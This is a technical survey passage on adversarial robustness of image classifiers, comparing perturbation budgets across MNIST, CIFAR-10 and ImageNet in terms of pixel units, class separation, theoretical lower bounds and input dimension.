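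AutoAttack lowered one robust ImageNet network's accuracy from 74.8% to 47.0% under the ℓ∞ budget, but only to 69.7% under the ℓ2 budget. A reader who assumed the two budgets were equally severe would conclude that the network resists ℓ2 attacks far better.

### Candidate common units

The table expresses the usual budgets in several units that could put different datasets on one scale. The figures in the last two rows are approximate because they use image lengths and pixel standard deviations taken from the constants that PyTorch users commonly apply to these datasets.

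| Unit | Formula | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMS perturbation | ε/√n, for an ℓ2 budget | 18.2/255 | 2.3/255 | 2.0/255 |
| Mean squared error | ε²/n, for an ℓ2 budget | 0.0051 | 0.00008 | 0.00006 |
| Length relative to the image | ε/‖x‖₂, for an ℓ2 budget | 0.21 | 0.017 | 0.015 |
| Pixel standard deviations | ε/σ, for an ℓ∞ budget | 0.97 | 0.13 | 0.07 |

**RMS and mean squared error.** Dong, Fu and colleagues (*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, 2019) measured ℓ2 attacks on ImageNet by RMS perturbation because their ImageNet models took images of different sizes. Their budget was $\sqrt{0.001}$, or about 8/255 per value. For a 224×224 image, that is an ℓ2 length of 12.3, four times the budget of 3.0 that later became usual. On CIFAR-10 they used the plain ℓ2 norm with a budget of 1.0, or about 4.6/255 per value. Their budget per value was therefore larger on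 ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, the reverse of current practice.

RMS weights all values equally, including those that carry no information. For example, some networks take MNIST digits with a black border that makes them 32×32. The border raises $n$ from 784 to 1,024, so the RMS of an ℓ2 budget of 2.0 falls from 18.2/255 to 15.9/255, although the digit and the budget are the same. RMS also doesn't show how concentrated a perturbation is. On ImageNet, an RMS perturbation of 2.0/255 could be a small change to every value or a change to only nine values, each moved from one end of its range to the other.

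Mean squared error is the square of RMS, so it has the same weaknesses and exaggerates the differences, increasing the gap between MNIST and CIFAR-10 from a factor of 8 to a factor of 63.

**Length relative to the image.** Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, divided the length of the smallest successful perturbation by the length of the image, then averaged over the test images:

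$$\hat\rho_{\mathrm{adv}} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{D}} \frac{\|\hat r(x)\|_2}{\|x\|_2}$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the test set and $\hat r(x)$ is the perturbation that their attack, DeepFool, finds for image $x$. Like FAB, DeepFool repeatedly steps towards the nearest estimated class boundary, but it stops as soon as the label changes. The factor of $\sqrt{n}$ in both lengths cancels, so the ratio equals the RMS of the perturbation divided by the RMS of the image.

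The six networks they tested had no defence. The average ratios were 0.20 and 0.11 for two MNIST networks, 0.030 and 0.023 for two CIFAR-10 networks, and 0.0027 and 0.0019 for two ImageNet networks. If those ratios used raw pixel values, the usual ℓ2 budget is about one to two times the average minimum adversarial distance on MNIST, somewhat less than that distance on CIFAR-10, and six to eight times that distance on ImageNet. By this comparison, ImageNet has the most demanding ℓ2 budget, although its change per value is the smallest. The comparison depends on the networks tested, which are old.

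The ratio also depends on brightness. A photographic negative of MNIST, with black digits on white, would be exactly as hard to attack, since a network could invert each image and then proceed as before. But a typical image's length would rise from about 9.4 to 25.8, which would cut the LeNet's ratio from 0.20 to about 0.07.

**Pixel standard deviations.** Dividing ε by σ, the standard deviation of a dataset's pixel values, accounts for differences in contrast between datasets. σ is usually taken as 0.308 for MNIST and, averaged over the colour channels, about 0.25 for CIFAR-10 and 0.226 for ImageNet. These values are close, so the division only reduces MNIST's ℓ∞ budget from 9.6 to 7.8 times CIFAR-10's.

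The budget in standard deviations also depends on how σ is calculated. Another widely copied set of CIFAR-10 constants averages about 0.20, apparently because somebody averaged the standard deviations of separate images instead of pooling all the pixels. That value makes the CIFAR-10 budget 0.16 standard deviations instead of 0.13. A pooled σ doesn't show where the variation occurs. MNIST's σ is high mainly because the images mix black background with white strokes, but the corners hardly vary.

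None of these units takes account of how much the classes differ, which is the argument for using class separation as a unit instead.

### Budgets after standardisation

Many networks don't work directly on values between 0 and 1. They first standardise each value by subtracting the dataset's mean, μ, and dividing by its standard deviation:

$$z = \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}$$

An attack that adds ε to $z$ changes the real image by only $\sigma\varepsilon$. On CIFAR-10, 8/255 becomes about 2/255, while ImageNet's 4/255 becomes 0.9/255 and MNIST's 0.3 becomes 0.09. The robust accuracy then looks too high because the attack was much weaker than the stated budget implies.

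To get the intended ℓ∞ attack, the researcher has to divide the budget by each colour channel's σ and also convert the valid pixel range. If the code keeps $z$ between 0 and 1, as it would for ordinary pixels, it restricts the real pixel values to between μ and μ+σ. On MNIST that is roughly 0.13 to 0.44, so the image could contain neither black nor white.

A simpler solution is to make standardisation the first layer of the classifier. The attack then works on ordinary pixel values and computes its gradients through that layer. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) do this for every model in *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* and express all their budgets on the 0-to-1 scale.

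### Enlarging images before the attack

Researchers sometimes enlarge CIFAR-10 images to use them with a network designed for ImageNet. Enlarging an image from 32 to 224 pixels a side multiplies the number of values by 49, from 3,072 to 150,528. The budget keeps its usual meaning if the attacker changes the image before the network enlarges it, but applying the same budget to the enlarged image is a different threat model.

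Suppose the enlargement copies each value into a block of 49. A perturbation of the small image, copied in the same way, has the same ℓ∞ size, seven times the ℓ2 length and 49 times the ℓ1 length. This affects a fixed budget differently in each norm:

- An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 still allows every old perturbation and adds many finer ones, so true robust accuracy can only fall or stay level. The maximum ℓ2 length rises from 1.74 to 12.2.
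- An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 now excludes most of the old perturbations. To keep them all, the researcher would have to raise it to 3.5, which is close to the usual ImageNet budget of 3.0.
- An ℓ1 budget of 12 would have to rise to 588.

The finer perturbations matter only if an attacker could submit the large image directly. If the system accepts only 32×32 files, robust accuracy on enlarged images understates the model's resistance to the attacks it will face.

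This problem also affects ImageNet, though less severely. Some networks take 299×299 images instead of 224×224, which raises $\sqrt{n}$ by a third. A fixed ℓ2 budget then allows a smaller change per value on the larger images, which is why Dong and colleagues switched to RMS.

### Why ℓ1 budgets need their own scaling

To keep the average change per value constant, an ℓ1 budget would have to scale with $n$, the number of values in an image, so ImageNet's budget would be 49 times CIFAR-10's. None of the papers here increases its budget nearly that much. Scionis and colleagues use 12 on CIFAR-10 and 40 on ImageNet, a ratio of 3.3. Shirian and colleagues attack ordinary models at 2 and 4 on the CIFAR datasets and at 10 and 20 on ImageNet, a ratio of 5. Tran and colleagues use a smaller budget on ImageNet, 6 instead of 12.

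Their ImageNet budget of 6 averages only about 0.01/255 per value, but with it AutoAttack in ℓ1 lowered the accuracy of the network described earlier from 74.8% to 50.6%, a much larger drop than in ℓ2. This average is a poor guide to the effect of an ℓ1 attack because such attacks tend to change a few values a lot and leave the rest alone.

Shirian and colleagues tested how much the attacks depend on those large changes. They kept the ℓ1 budget fixed and added a cap on the change to any single value:

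$$\|\delta\|_1 \le B, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty \le c, \qquad x+\delta \in [0,1]^n$$

A cap of 1 gives the ordinary ℓ1 attack. They lowered the cap in steps from 64/255 to 2/255 and ran three attacks with 100 steps each: an ℓ1 version of APGD; SLIDE, which changes only the values with the steepest gradients; and FMN, which searches for the smallest successful perturbation. They used two ordinary networks for each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, which made 18 combinations of network and attack. For each combination, they found the lowest cap that kept at least 95% of the uncapped attack's success rate.

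At the larger budgets of 4 and 20, a cap of 32/255 or tighter was enough in all 18 cases. At the selected caps, the attacks kept a median of 97% of their success, and the largest single change typically fell by 80%. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, APGD succeeded on 89.0% of images without a cap and 85.0% with a cap of 4/255. The capped perturbations stayed within ImageNet's usual ℓ∞ budget and used less than 1% of the ℓ1 length that budget allows.

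The attacks have to find these more even perturbations during the search. On a CIFAR-10 network, FMN's success rate was 91.9% when the cap applied throughout the search, but 3.8% when the researchers clipped the finished perturbations. Clipping removes part of the perturbation without letting the attack use the freed budget elsewhere.

Shirian and colleagues measure how widely a perturbation is spread with $\|\delta\|_1^2/\|\delta\|_2^2$, which equals $k$ when $k$ values change by the same amount and the others don't change. They compared capped and uncapped APGD perturbations with nearly equal ℓ1 lengths. The cap raised the median from 37 to 90 values on CIFAR-10 and from 215 to 1,770 on ImageNet, which is still only about 1% of the image.

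These counts suggest why scaling an ℓ1 budget in proportion to $n$ would be excessive. The number of values grows 49-fold from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet, but the uncapped attack's effective count grew only about sixfold, close to the fivefold difference in budget. This is weak evidence for a fivefold ratio because a larger budget lets an attack change more values and the two networks differ. With the cap, the count grew about 20-fold, so the appropriate scaling probably also depends on how concentrated a change the threat model allows.

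Some of the success retained under a cap may reflect weak uncapped attacks. On an ImageNet vision transformer, APGD succeeded on 63.5% of images without a cap and 78.8% with a cap of 32/255. Every perturbation that obeys the cap is also allowed without it, so the uncapped search must have missed adversarial examples for many images. On a ResNet-50, using five runs instead of one reduced a similar gap from 4 percentage points to 2.

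Results were less uniform for adversarially trained models. APGD kept less than 95% of its success under every cap against two transformers trained for ℓ∞ robustness, one on CIFAR-10 and one on ImageNet. At a budget of 20, its uncapped success rate against the ImageNet model was only 20.8%, so Shirian and colleagues also tested that model at 255. They chose extra budgets separately for each robust model to avoid success rates near zero or 100%, and compared results only within the same model.

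## How far apart the classes of a dataset lie

Researchers can also compare a perturbation budget with the distance between classes. If even the most similar images of a 3 and an 8 in a dataset differ a lot, it may be reasonable to expect a model to withstand large changes to either. But even a small budget may be too large if two classes contain nearly identical images.

Class separation is the distance between the closest two images with different labels. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, call a dataset $r$-separated if any two images from different classes are at least $2r$ apart:

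$$\min_{x \in \mathcal{X}^{(i)},\; x' \in \mathcal{X}^{(j)}} \mathrm{dist}(x, x') \ge 2r \quad \text{for all classes } i \neq j$$

The factor of 2 arises because the attacker may change either image. Suppose a 3 and an 8 are 0.8 apart in ℓ∞. With a budget of 0.4, the attacker can move every pixel of the 3 halfway towards the 8, or every pixel of the 8 halfway towards the 3. Both attacks produce the same image, and the classifier gives it a single label, so at least one of them succeeds. With a budget below 0.4, no image is within reach of both. Accuracy and robustness therefore start to conflict when the budget is half the distance between two images, before the attacker can turn one fully into the other.

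The ratio ε/$r$ gives the budget as a share of this limit. It avoids some problems of units based on pixel values. Rescaling all the pixels by one factor multiplies both ε and $r$ by that factor, so the ratio stays the same. Replacing the images with their photographic negatives also leaves the ratio unchanged, because the distances between images stay the same.

### From separated classes to a robust classifier

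Yang and colleagues were responding to claims that a model has to give up accuracy to become robust. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Assume that the classes are $r$-separated.
2. For each class $i$, let $f_i(x) = \mathrm{dist}(x, \mathcal{X}^{(i)})/r$. This is the distance from $x$ to the nearest image of that class, in units of $r$.
3. Moving $x$ by some distance can't change its distance to a class by more than that. A perturbation of size $r$ or less therefore changes each $f_i$ by at most 1. Mathematicians call a function with such a limit on its rate of change locally Lipschitz.
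4. Let the classifier choose the class with the smallest $f_i$.
5. For an unaltered image of class $y$, $f_y$ is 0 and every other $f_i$ is at least 2. After the attack, $f_y$ is at most 1 and every other $f_i$ is at least 1, so $y$ still has the smallest value. (A tie is possible only at a budget of exactly $r$.)

This classifier is right about every image and about every perturbation of it smaller than $r$.

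The proof is sound, but it shows only that such a classifier exists, not that adversarial training or any other method will find it. The classifier also depends on the distance to the nearest possible image of each class, including images that nobody has collected. A dataset is only a sample, and unseen images of different classes may be closer together than any such pair in the dataset. Yang and colleagues accept this, but they point out that test images are also far from training images of other classes, so very close pairs must at least be rare.

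Yang and colleagues argue mainly against *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, which proves that the two conflict for an artificial distribution. In that distribution, one input value nearly always gives the correct label, while the others are noisy clues whose averages differ by $2r$ between the classes. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of $2r$ can make all the noisy clues point to the wrong class. Yang and colleagues reply that the classes of real images are separated and that typical budgets are far below $r$.

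### Measured distances

To support this reply, they measured ℓ∞ distances in four datasets. The last column of the table shows each budget divided by half the separation between training images.

| Dataset | ℓ∞ budget | Closest training images | Closest test and training images | Budget / half the training separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 81% |
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 27% |
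| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 66% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 29% |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 6% |

Every budget is below the limit at which two images can become indistinguishable. How far below depends on the dataset and, for MNIST, on which of its two customary budgets one uses. Yang and colleagues list only 0.1, which is well below the limit, while 0.3 is four fifths of it.

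Restricted ImageNet's share is only 6% partly because its budget is unusually small. At 4/255, the usual ImageNet budget, the share would be about 17%. In *Adversarial Feature Alignment*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2024) measured a larger separation for Restricted ImageNet, 0.235, which would lower the 17% to 13%. The full ImageNet has more images and finer classes, so its closest two images from different classes may well be nearer to each other.

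The minimum distance between classes can depend on a single bad image. Yang and colleagues found one SVHN image that appears twice with different labels, and another image that is very noisy. SVHN's separation is 0.094 only when these three examples, out of 73,257, are removed. With the duplicates included, it is zero, and no classifier could be fully accurate even without an attack. Restricted ImageNet had three pairs of duplicates and two very noisy images. In practice, such cases would have a negligible effect on a classifier's accuracy.

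Risse and colleagues measured distances in more datasets and norms. German Traffic Signs contains photographs of road signs in 43 classes, and Tiny ImageNet contains 64×64 photographs in 200 classes. The training budgets are those of the models whose ℓ∞ robustness the researchers compared across datasets.

| Dataset | Images used | Smallest ℓ∞ distance | Smallest ℓ2 distance | Smallest ℓ1 distance | ℓ∞ training budget | Budget / half the ℓ∞ distance |
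|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10,000 | 0.88 | 3.03 | 19.2 | 0.1 | 23% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10,000 | 0.36 | 2.00 | 24.9 | 0.1 | 56% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 0.27 | 3.61 | 130.8 | 2/255 | 6% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 98,139 | 0.27 | 5.24 | 369.3 | – | – |
| German Traffic Signs | 10,000 | 0.07 | 0.90 | 31.5 | 4/255 | 45% |

Risse and colleagues report larger ℓ∞ distances than Yang and colleagues, at 0.88 instead of 0.737 for MNIST and 0.27 instead of 0.212 for CIFAR-10. This is probably because they used subsets of 10,000 images, whereas the full training sets have 60,000 and 50,000. The full MNIST training set contains about 36 times as many pairs as such a subset, so its closest pair is likely to be closer. For the same reason, even the full training set probably overstates the separation of all possible digits. Risse and colleagues also removed duplicates and corrupted images before measuring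 the distances.

On CIFAR-10, any classifier must start to trade accuracy against robustness when the attack budget reaches half the distance between the two closest images of different classes. Half that distance is about 0.135 in the subset used by Risse and colleagues and 0.106 in the full training set. They write that the trade-off starts at about 0.25 because an attacker can then turn an image of one class into an image of another, but that budget is roughly the full distance between the two images.

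### Do budgets follow separation?

The distance between classes is consistent with the different budgets used on MNIST and German Traffic Signs. On MNIST, an ℓ∞ distance of 0.88 means that turning one digit into another requires changing at least one pixel from nearly black to nearly white, or the reverse, so a budget of 0.3 is possible. On German Traffic Signs, the same budget would be more than four times the distance between the closest two signs. Even 8/255 would use 90% of the available room, which is half that distance.

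On other datasets, the budget matches the separation less well. SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 all have a budget of 8/255, although SVHN's separation is less than half of CIFAR-10's and CIFAR-100's is smaller still. Park and colleagues give CIFAR-100's separation as 0.067, which would make the budget 94% of half that distance. That value is doubtful, because they also report a smallest distance of zero in ℓ1 and ℓ2. Images at zero distance are identical, so their ℓ∞ distance must be zero too. CIFAR-100 probably contains some identical images with different labels that the ℓ∞ measurement left out. Whether the separation is 0.067 or zero, researchers evidently chose CIFAR-100's budget to match CIFAR-10's rather than to suit CIFAR-100's own separation.

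The explanation is weakest for norms other than ℓ∞. The next table combines the distances that Park and colleagues measured between training images with the budgets that Maini and colleagues used. For CIFAR-10's ℓ∞ budget, it uses the more common 0.031 instead.

| Norm | MNIST budget | MNIST separation | Budget / half the separation | CIFAR-10 budget | CIFAR-10 separation | Budget / half the separation |
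|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 0.3 | 0.737 | 81% | 0.031 | 0.211 | 29% |
| ℓ2 | 2.0 | 2.40 | 167% | 0.5 | 2.83 | 35% |
| ℓ1 | 10 | 14.6 | 137% | 12 | 65.9 | 36% |

In ℓ2, MNIST's classes are closer together than CIFAR-10's, but MNIST's budget is four times as large. MNIST's ℓ2 and ℓ1 budgets both exceed half the smallest distance between differently labelled training images, so no classifier can be robust on every training image. This may affect few images, since an ℓ2 budget of 2.0 creates a conflict only between differently labelled images less than about 4.0 apart.

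CIFAR-10's budgets use about a third of the room in all three norms, so they agree more closely by this measure than in any of the pixel-based units. But nothing suggests that researchers aimed for a third, and MNIST's budgets show no such pattern.

*A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (2026) still assumes that classes lie a minimum distance apart. It defines an adversarial attack as a perturbation that causes a misclassification and is smaller than half that distance. Under this definition, some perturbations within MNIST's ℓ2 budget would not count as adversarial attacks.

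### Does separation predict robustness?

Separation could still help predict which datasets are hard to defend, even if nobody used it to choose the budgets. If so, a model should have higher robust accuracy when the attack budget is a small fraction of the limit than when it is a large fraction.

The results of Yang and colleagues don't show this pattern. Budgets of 0.1 on MNIST and 0.031 on CIFAR-10 use almost the same share of the room, 27% and 29%, but robust accuracy after adversarial training was 97–98% on MNIST and 44% on CIFAR-10. SVHN reached 54%, more than CIFAR-10, although its budget uses 66% of the room. Restricted ImageNet reached 82% at a share of 6%. These figures come from only ten steps of PGD, but a longer attack is unlikely to close the gap of more than 50 points between MNIST and CIFAR-10. Even at 0.3, where the share is 81%, the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues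 kept about 88% accuracy in tests by Croce and Hein.

Risse and colleagues made a similar prediction, expecting CIFAR-10 to be less robust than Fashion-MNIST based on the distances between classes. They write that their robustness curves did not confirm this in the way they expected, which could mean that the difference was absent or that it was larger than expected. The second reading seems more likely, because the smallest ℓ∞ distances differ by only a quarter, while a CIFAR-10 model trained with the same method had an 84% error rate at 8/255. The models are also a poor test of the effect of separation, because the Fashion-MNIST model's training budget was almost 13 times that of the CIFAR-10 model.

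In *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness*, Siedel, Vock and colleagues (2022) tested whether anything special happens at half the separation. They used random noise instead of attacks, changing each pixel value by a random amount up to a fixed limit. For CIFAR-10, half the separation is 0.106, or 27/255. They trained networks with eight noise limits from 0 to 0.15 and tested each network at all eight, averaging over 20 runs.

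If half the separation were the natural scale for robustness, training with noise up to 0.106 might be expected to help and training with more to hurt. In fact, accuracy on clean images peaked at a training limit of 0.01, with 91.9%, compared with 91.7% without noise and 86.1% at 0.106. The highest accuracy in the whole experiment, 91.96%, came from training at 0.02 and testing at 0.01. Both training limits are below a fifth of the value based on separation. (The gain over training without noise was too small to be statistically significant.)

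Accuracy didn't drop suddenly at half the separation either. A network trained with noise up to 0.07 had 89.9% accuracy at a test limit of 0.07, 88.3% at 0.106 and 77.3% at 0.15. On a simple dataset with two input values, the best training limit was 0.007, well above half the separation (0.004). Siedel and colleagues suggest that most points there are much further from the other class than the closest pair is. The best training limit was above half the separation on this dataset and far below it on the other, so the separation gives little guidance on how much noise to use. However, random noise is much milder than an attack of the same size, so the best budget for adversarial training could be different.

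Siedel and colleagues nevertheless propose half the separation as a standard noise level for tests, because any loss of accuracy there is avoidable in principle. Their measure is the relative change in accuracy:

$$\mathrm{MSCR} = \frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{noisy}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{clean}}}{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{clean}}}$$

For the network trained without noise, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 59.3%, a relative loss of about 35%. On the simple dataset, the loss was only 0.1%. So although the rule for choosing a test level for each dataset is clear, it doesn't make the levels equally difficult.

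### Why separated images can still be hard to classify

*Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) describes a network built on the same idea as the theorem. Each unit calculates the ℓ∞ distance between its input and a stored set of numbers, so changing each pixel by at most ε can change each output by at most ε. Such a change therefore can't alter the network's answer if its highest score exceeds the next by more than 2ε. The network's certified accuracy is the share of images it classifies correctly with this guarantee, which no future attack within ε can reduce.

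"Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets" proves that a two-layer network with one hidden unit per training image can reach 100% certified accuracy on any $r$-separated training set. Each hidden unit stores one training image, and the output for a class is minus the distance to the nearest training image of that class. But a network of distance units trained on CIFAR-10 reached only 40.06% certified accuracy at 8/255, up from the previous 33.30%.

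The constructed network is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each image the label of the closest training image. Park and colleagues tested such a classifier with ℓ∞ distances. Its accuracy on unattacked test images was 78.9% on MNIST, 21.2% on Restricted ImageNet, 18.2% on CIFAR-10 and 4.5% on CIFAR-100. A network can therefore be perfectly robust on CIFAR-10's training images and still misclassify about four out of five test images.

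Separation guarantees a distance between classes, but a new image can still be far from the others in its own class. Park and colleagues therefore require a dataset to be "aligned", meaning that any two images of the same class are closer together than any two images of different classes. A nearest-neighbour classifier is always right on such data. None of the five datasets they tested is close to aligned, because in each one the largest ℓ∞ distance within a class is 1.0, the maximum possible.

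They go too far in concluding that a conflict between accuracy and robustness is built into the images after all. Alignment is enough for a nearest-neighbour classifier to succeed, but other classifiers can succeed without it. MNIST isn't aligned either, yet Yang and colleagues' adversarially trained networks classified over 99% of clean digits correctly and 97–98% under attack at 0.1.

The main difficulty on CIFAR-10 seems to be generalisation. Yang and colleagues' adversarially trained network had about 93% robust accuracy on its training images and 44% on test images. For SVHN, the figures were about 80% and 54%. Training had therefore found a classifier close to the one in the theorem for the training images, but its robustness didn't carry over to new ones. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training to reduce overfitting, narrowed the gap. It raised robust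 accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 48.6% to 52.3% with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that balances accuracy against stability, but made almost no difference with standard adversarial training.

### Separation and network size

Even memorising the training images robustly may take a larger network when the budget is close to the limit. In *The Cost of Robustness*, Kim, Moon and Yun (2025) studied how many parameters a network needs to correctly label $N$ training images and every point within a given ℓ2 distance of them. They show that this number depends on the budget ε and the separation $r$ only through their ratio, ρ = ε/$r$. The task is impossible when ρ is greater than 1.

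For some datasets, the first hidden layer needs at least $\rho^2 \min\{N-1, n\}$ units, where $n$ is the input dimension. Once $\rho$ exceeds $1/(5\sqrt{n})$, a number of parameters roughly proportional to $N n^2 \rho^4$ is always enough, so doubling the budget multiplies that number by 16. Kim and colleagues also prove that if $\rho$ is at most $1/(5N\sqrt{n})$, robust memorisation needs no more parameters than ordinary memorisation, up to logarithmic factors. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, that limit is about one in 14 million, far below the ratio for any budget in use.

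In ℓ∞, some datasets need a first layer of at least $\min\{N-1, n\}$ units once the ratio exceeds one half. MNIST at 0.3 and SVHN at 8/255 are above that threshold, while CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is below it. But these are worst-case results for specially constructed datasets, so they don't show that MNIST needs 784 units in the first layer, and a layer of that size would be easy to build anyway. The results also concern only the training images, so they can't explain why a network fails to generalise.

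### Counting the conflicts

The smallest distance between classes can be the same for a dataset with one close pair of images as for a dataset with thousands. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) gives a way to count conflicts between classes. Two images from different classes conflict if some perturbed image is within the attack budget of both. Suppose two classes have $m$ images each, and $k$ is the largest number of conflicting pairs that can be formed using each image only once. Any classifier must get at least one image wrong in each of these pairs, so its robust error is at least $k/(2m)$. With 5,000 images per class and 100 pairs, for example, the error is at least 1%.

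Their theorem extends this to probability distributions, using optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest cost. Moving an image onto one of the other class costs 0 if the two conflict and 1 if they don't. If $C$ is the lowest possible average cost and the two classes are equally common, then

$$\min_h L(h) = \frac{1-C}{2}$$

where $L(h)$ is the robust error of classifier $h$. The bound is exact when the choice of classifier is unrestricted. For a limited family, such as networks of a particular design, the lowest achievable error may be higher.

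Two classes can have zero separation and still allow a low robust error. Suppose each input is a single number, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 around a mean of 4 in one class and −4 in the other. Both distributions cover all numbers, so the separation is zero and the theorem of Yang and colleagues doesn't apply at any positive budget. But few inputs fall near the middle, so the formula of Bhagoji and colleagues gives a lowest possible robust error of only 0.13% at a budget of 1.

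For real datasets, the bound is zero whenever the budget is less than half the separation, because no two images from different classes can then be changed into the same image. Yang and colleagues report that earlier work found the bound to be zero at typical budgets. Bhagoji and colleagues compared their bound with the error of robustly trained networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. The networks' error exceeded the bound by more as the budget grew, especially on CIFAR-10. Overlap between the classes in these datasets therefore explains little of the networks' error at the usual CIFAR-10 budget.

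Later work generalised the bounds. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) derives explicit limits from the geometry of high-dimensional distributions. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) covers more than two classes and other ways of scoring errors. In its calculation for the MNIST digits 1, 4, 7 and 9, the lowest possible risk rises with the budget in both ℓ2 and ℓ∞. The calculation uses only 50 images of each digit, so it probably misses most of the closest pairs in the full dataset.

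### Distances inside a network

Some recent work measures the separation between classes using a network's features instead of pixels. Features are the numbers that the network computes from an image before it chooses a label. *RDI* (2025) scores a model's robustness by how far apart the feature vectors of different classes lie and how tightly each class clusters. It reports that more robust models generally have classes that are farther apart and more tightly clustered.

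Feature distances between clean images can be a misleading measure of how well a network separates classes, as Park and colleagues found on CIFAR-10. In an ordinary ResNet-18, the smallest ℓ1 distance between the features of test and training images from different classes was 1.36, compared with 0.97 in an adversarially trained one. A nearest-neighbour classifier using the ordinary network's features had 92.7% accuracy, far above the 18.2% for raw pixels compared by ℓ∞ distance. Under attack at 8/255, its accuracy fell to zero because the attack moved the features across the gap between classes, while the same method on the adversarially trained network's features kept 47.8%. Feature distances also differ from network to network, so they can't serve as a fixed scale for choosing a dataset's perturbation budget.

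## Input dimension and image resolution

Image size might explain why networks are so much less robust on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, whereas class separation does not. The input dimension grows about fourfold from MNIST to CIFAR-10 and 49-fold from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet. An attacker who can change more values may need to change each one less, in which case larger images would need smaller ℓ∞ budgets.

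### The gradient argument

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, calculate how far an attack can raise a network's loss. For a small perturbation δ, the loss is nearly linear, so the rise is about the sum of each change multiplied by its gradient:

$$L(x+\delta) - L(x) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\,\delta_i$$

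An ℓ∞ attacker makes this sum as large as possible by moving every value by ε in the direction that raises the loss. All the terms are then positive, and the loss rises by

$$\varepsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\right| = \varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x L\|_1$$

To first order, an ℓ∞ attacker can raise the loss by the budget times the ℓ1 norm of the gradient. An ℓ2 attacker can raise it by the budget times the gradient's ℓ2 norm. An ℓ1 attacker does best by changing only the input value with the steepest gradient, which raises the loss by the budget times the gradient's largest component in absolute value.

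A single neuron illustrates how these norms depend on image size. It multiplies each of $n$ inputs by a weight and adds up the results. Before training, the weights are random, with a typical size of $1/\sqrt{n}$, which keeps the output at about the same size for any $n$. The weights are also the gradient of the output, and their absolute values add up to about $n \times 1/\sqrt{n} = \sqrt{n}$, so an ℓ∞ attack can change the output by about $\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$. Random changes of size ε mostly cancel out and change the output by only about ε at any image size.

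Simon-Gabriel and colleagues take into account that weights shrink as the image grows, and prove that vulnerability grows in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$ for untrained networks with many layers, both fully connected and convolutional. The number and arrangement of layers make almost no difference to this rate. Their proof doesn't cover networks with residual connections, such as ResNet-50. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier predicted growth in proportion to $n$ itself, which would be true if the weights stayed the same size.

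Suppose two tests are equally hard if the attack can raise the loss by the same amount in both. The argument then predicts how budgets should change between datasets, and the table compares these predictions with the usual budgets.

| Norm | MNIST to CIFAR-10, predicted | MNIST to CIFAR-10, in use | CIFAR-10 to ImageNet, predicted | CIFAR-10 to ImageNet, in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | ÷ 2 | ÷ 9.6 | ÷ 7 | ÷ 2 |
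| ℓ2 | no change | ÷ 4 | no change | × 6 |
| ℓ1 | × 2 | × 1.2 | × 7 | × 3.3 to × 5 |

In ℓ∞, the budget falls far too much from MNIST to CIFAR-10 and far too little from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet. MNIST's budget of 0.3 would correspond to 0.15 on CIFAR-10, almost five times the budget in use. By the same reasoning, the usual 4/255 on ImageNet is 3.5 times as severe as 8/255 on CIFAR-10. These two errors partly cancel, so MNIST's budget would correspond to 5.5/255 on ImageNet, fairly close to the 4/255 in use.

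### Gradients after training

The argument applies to untrained networks, so it matters in practice only if the $\sqrt{n}$ growth survives training. To test this, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels a side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying adjacent pixels. They trained convolutional networks at each size, keeping the number of parameters the same and spreading out the filters to cover the same part of the picture. They then attacked the networks with PGD at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.08% of the pixel range, or 0.2/255.

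After ordinary training, the gradient's ℓ1 norm on test images still grew in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$, and the larger images were easier to attack. Accuracy on unattacked images was the same at all four sizes.

Adversarial training weakened this effect. The larger the attack budget used in training, the less the gradient grew with image size, until the growth disappeared. Accuracy fell little until the growth had almost disappeared. The curves of accuracy against vulnerability overlapped for the four image sizes. An adversarially trained network therefore did as well on enlarged images as on the originals, as if it had first shrunk them back to 32×32.

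Enlarging images adds no detail, so the researchers also tested the effect of shrinking them. They took about 80,000 ImageNet photographs at 256×256, merged their labels into 12 broad classes and made smaller copies. Vulnerability depended on image size much as it had in the first experiment. But adversarial training achieved better combinations of accuracy and robustness on the originals than on the shrunken copies, evidently because the extra detail helped the defender more than the extra pixel values helped the attacker.

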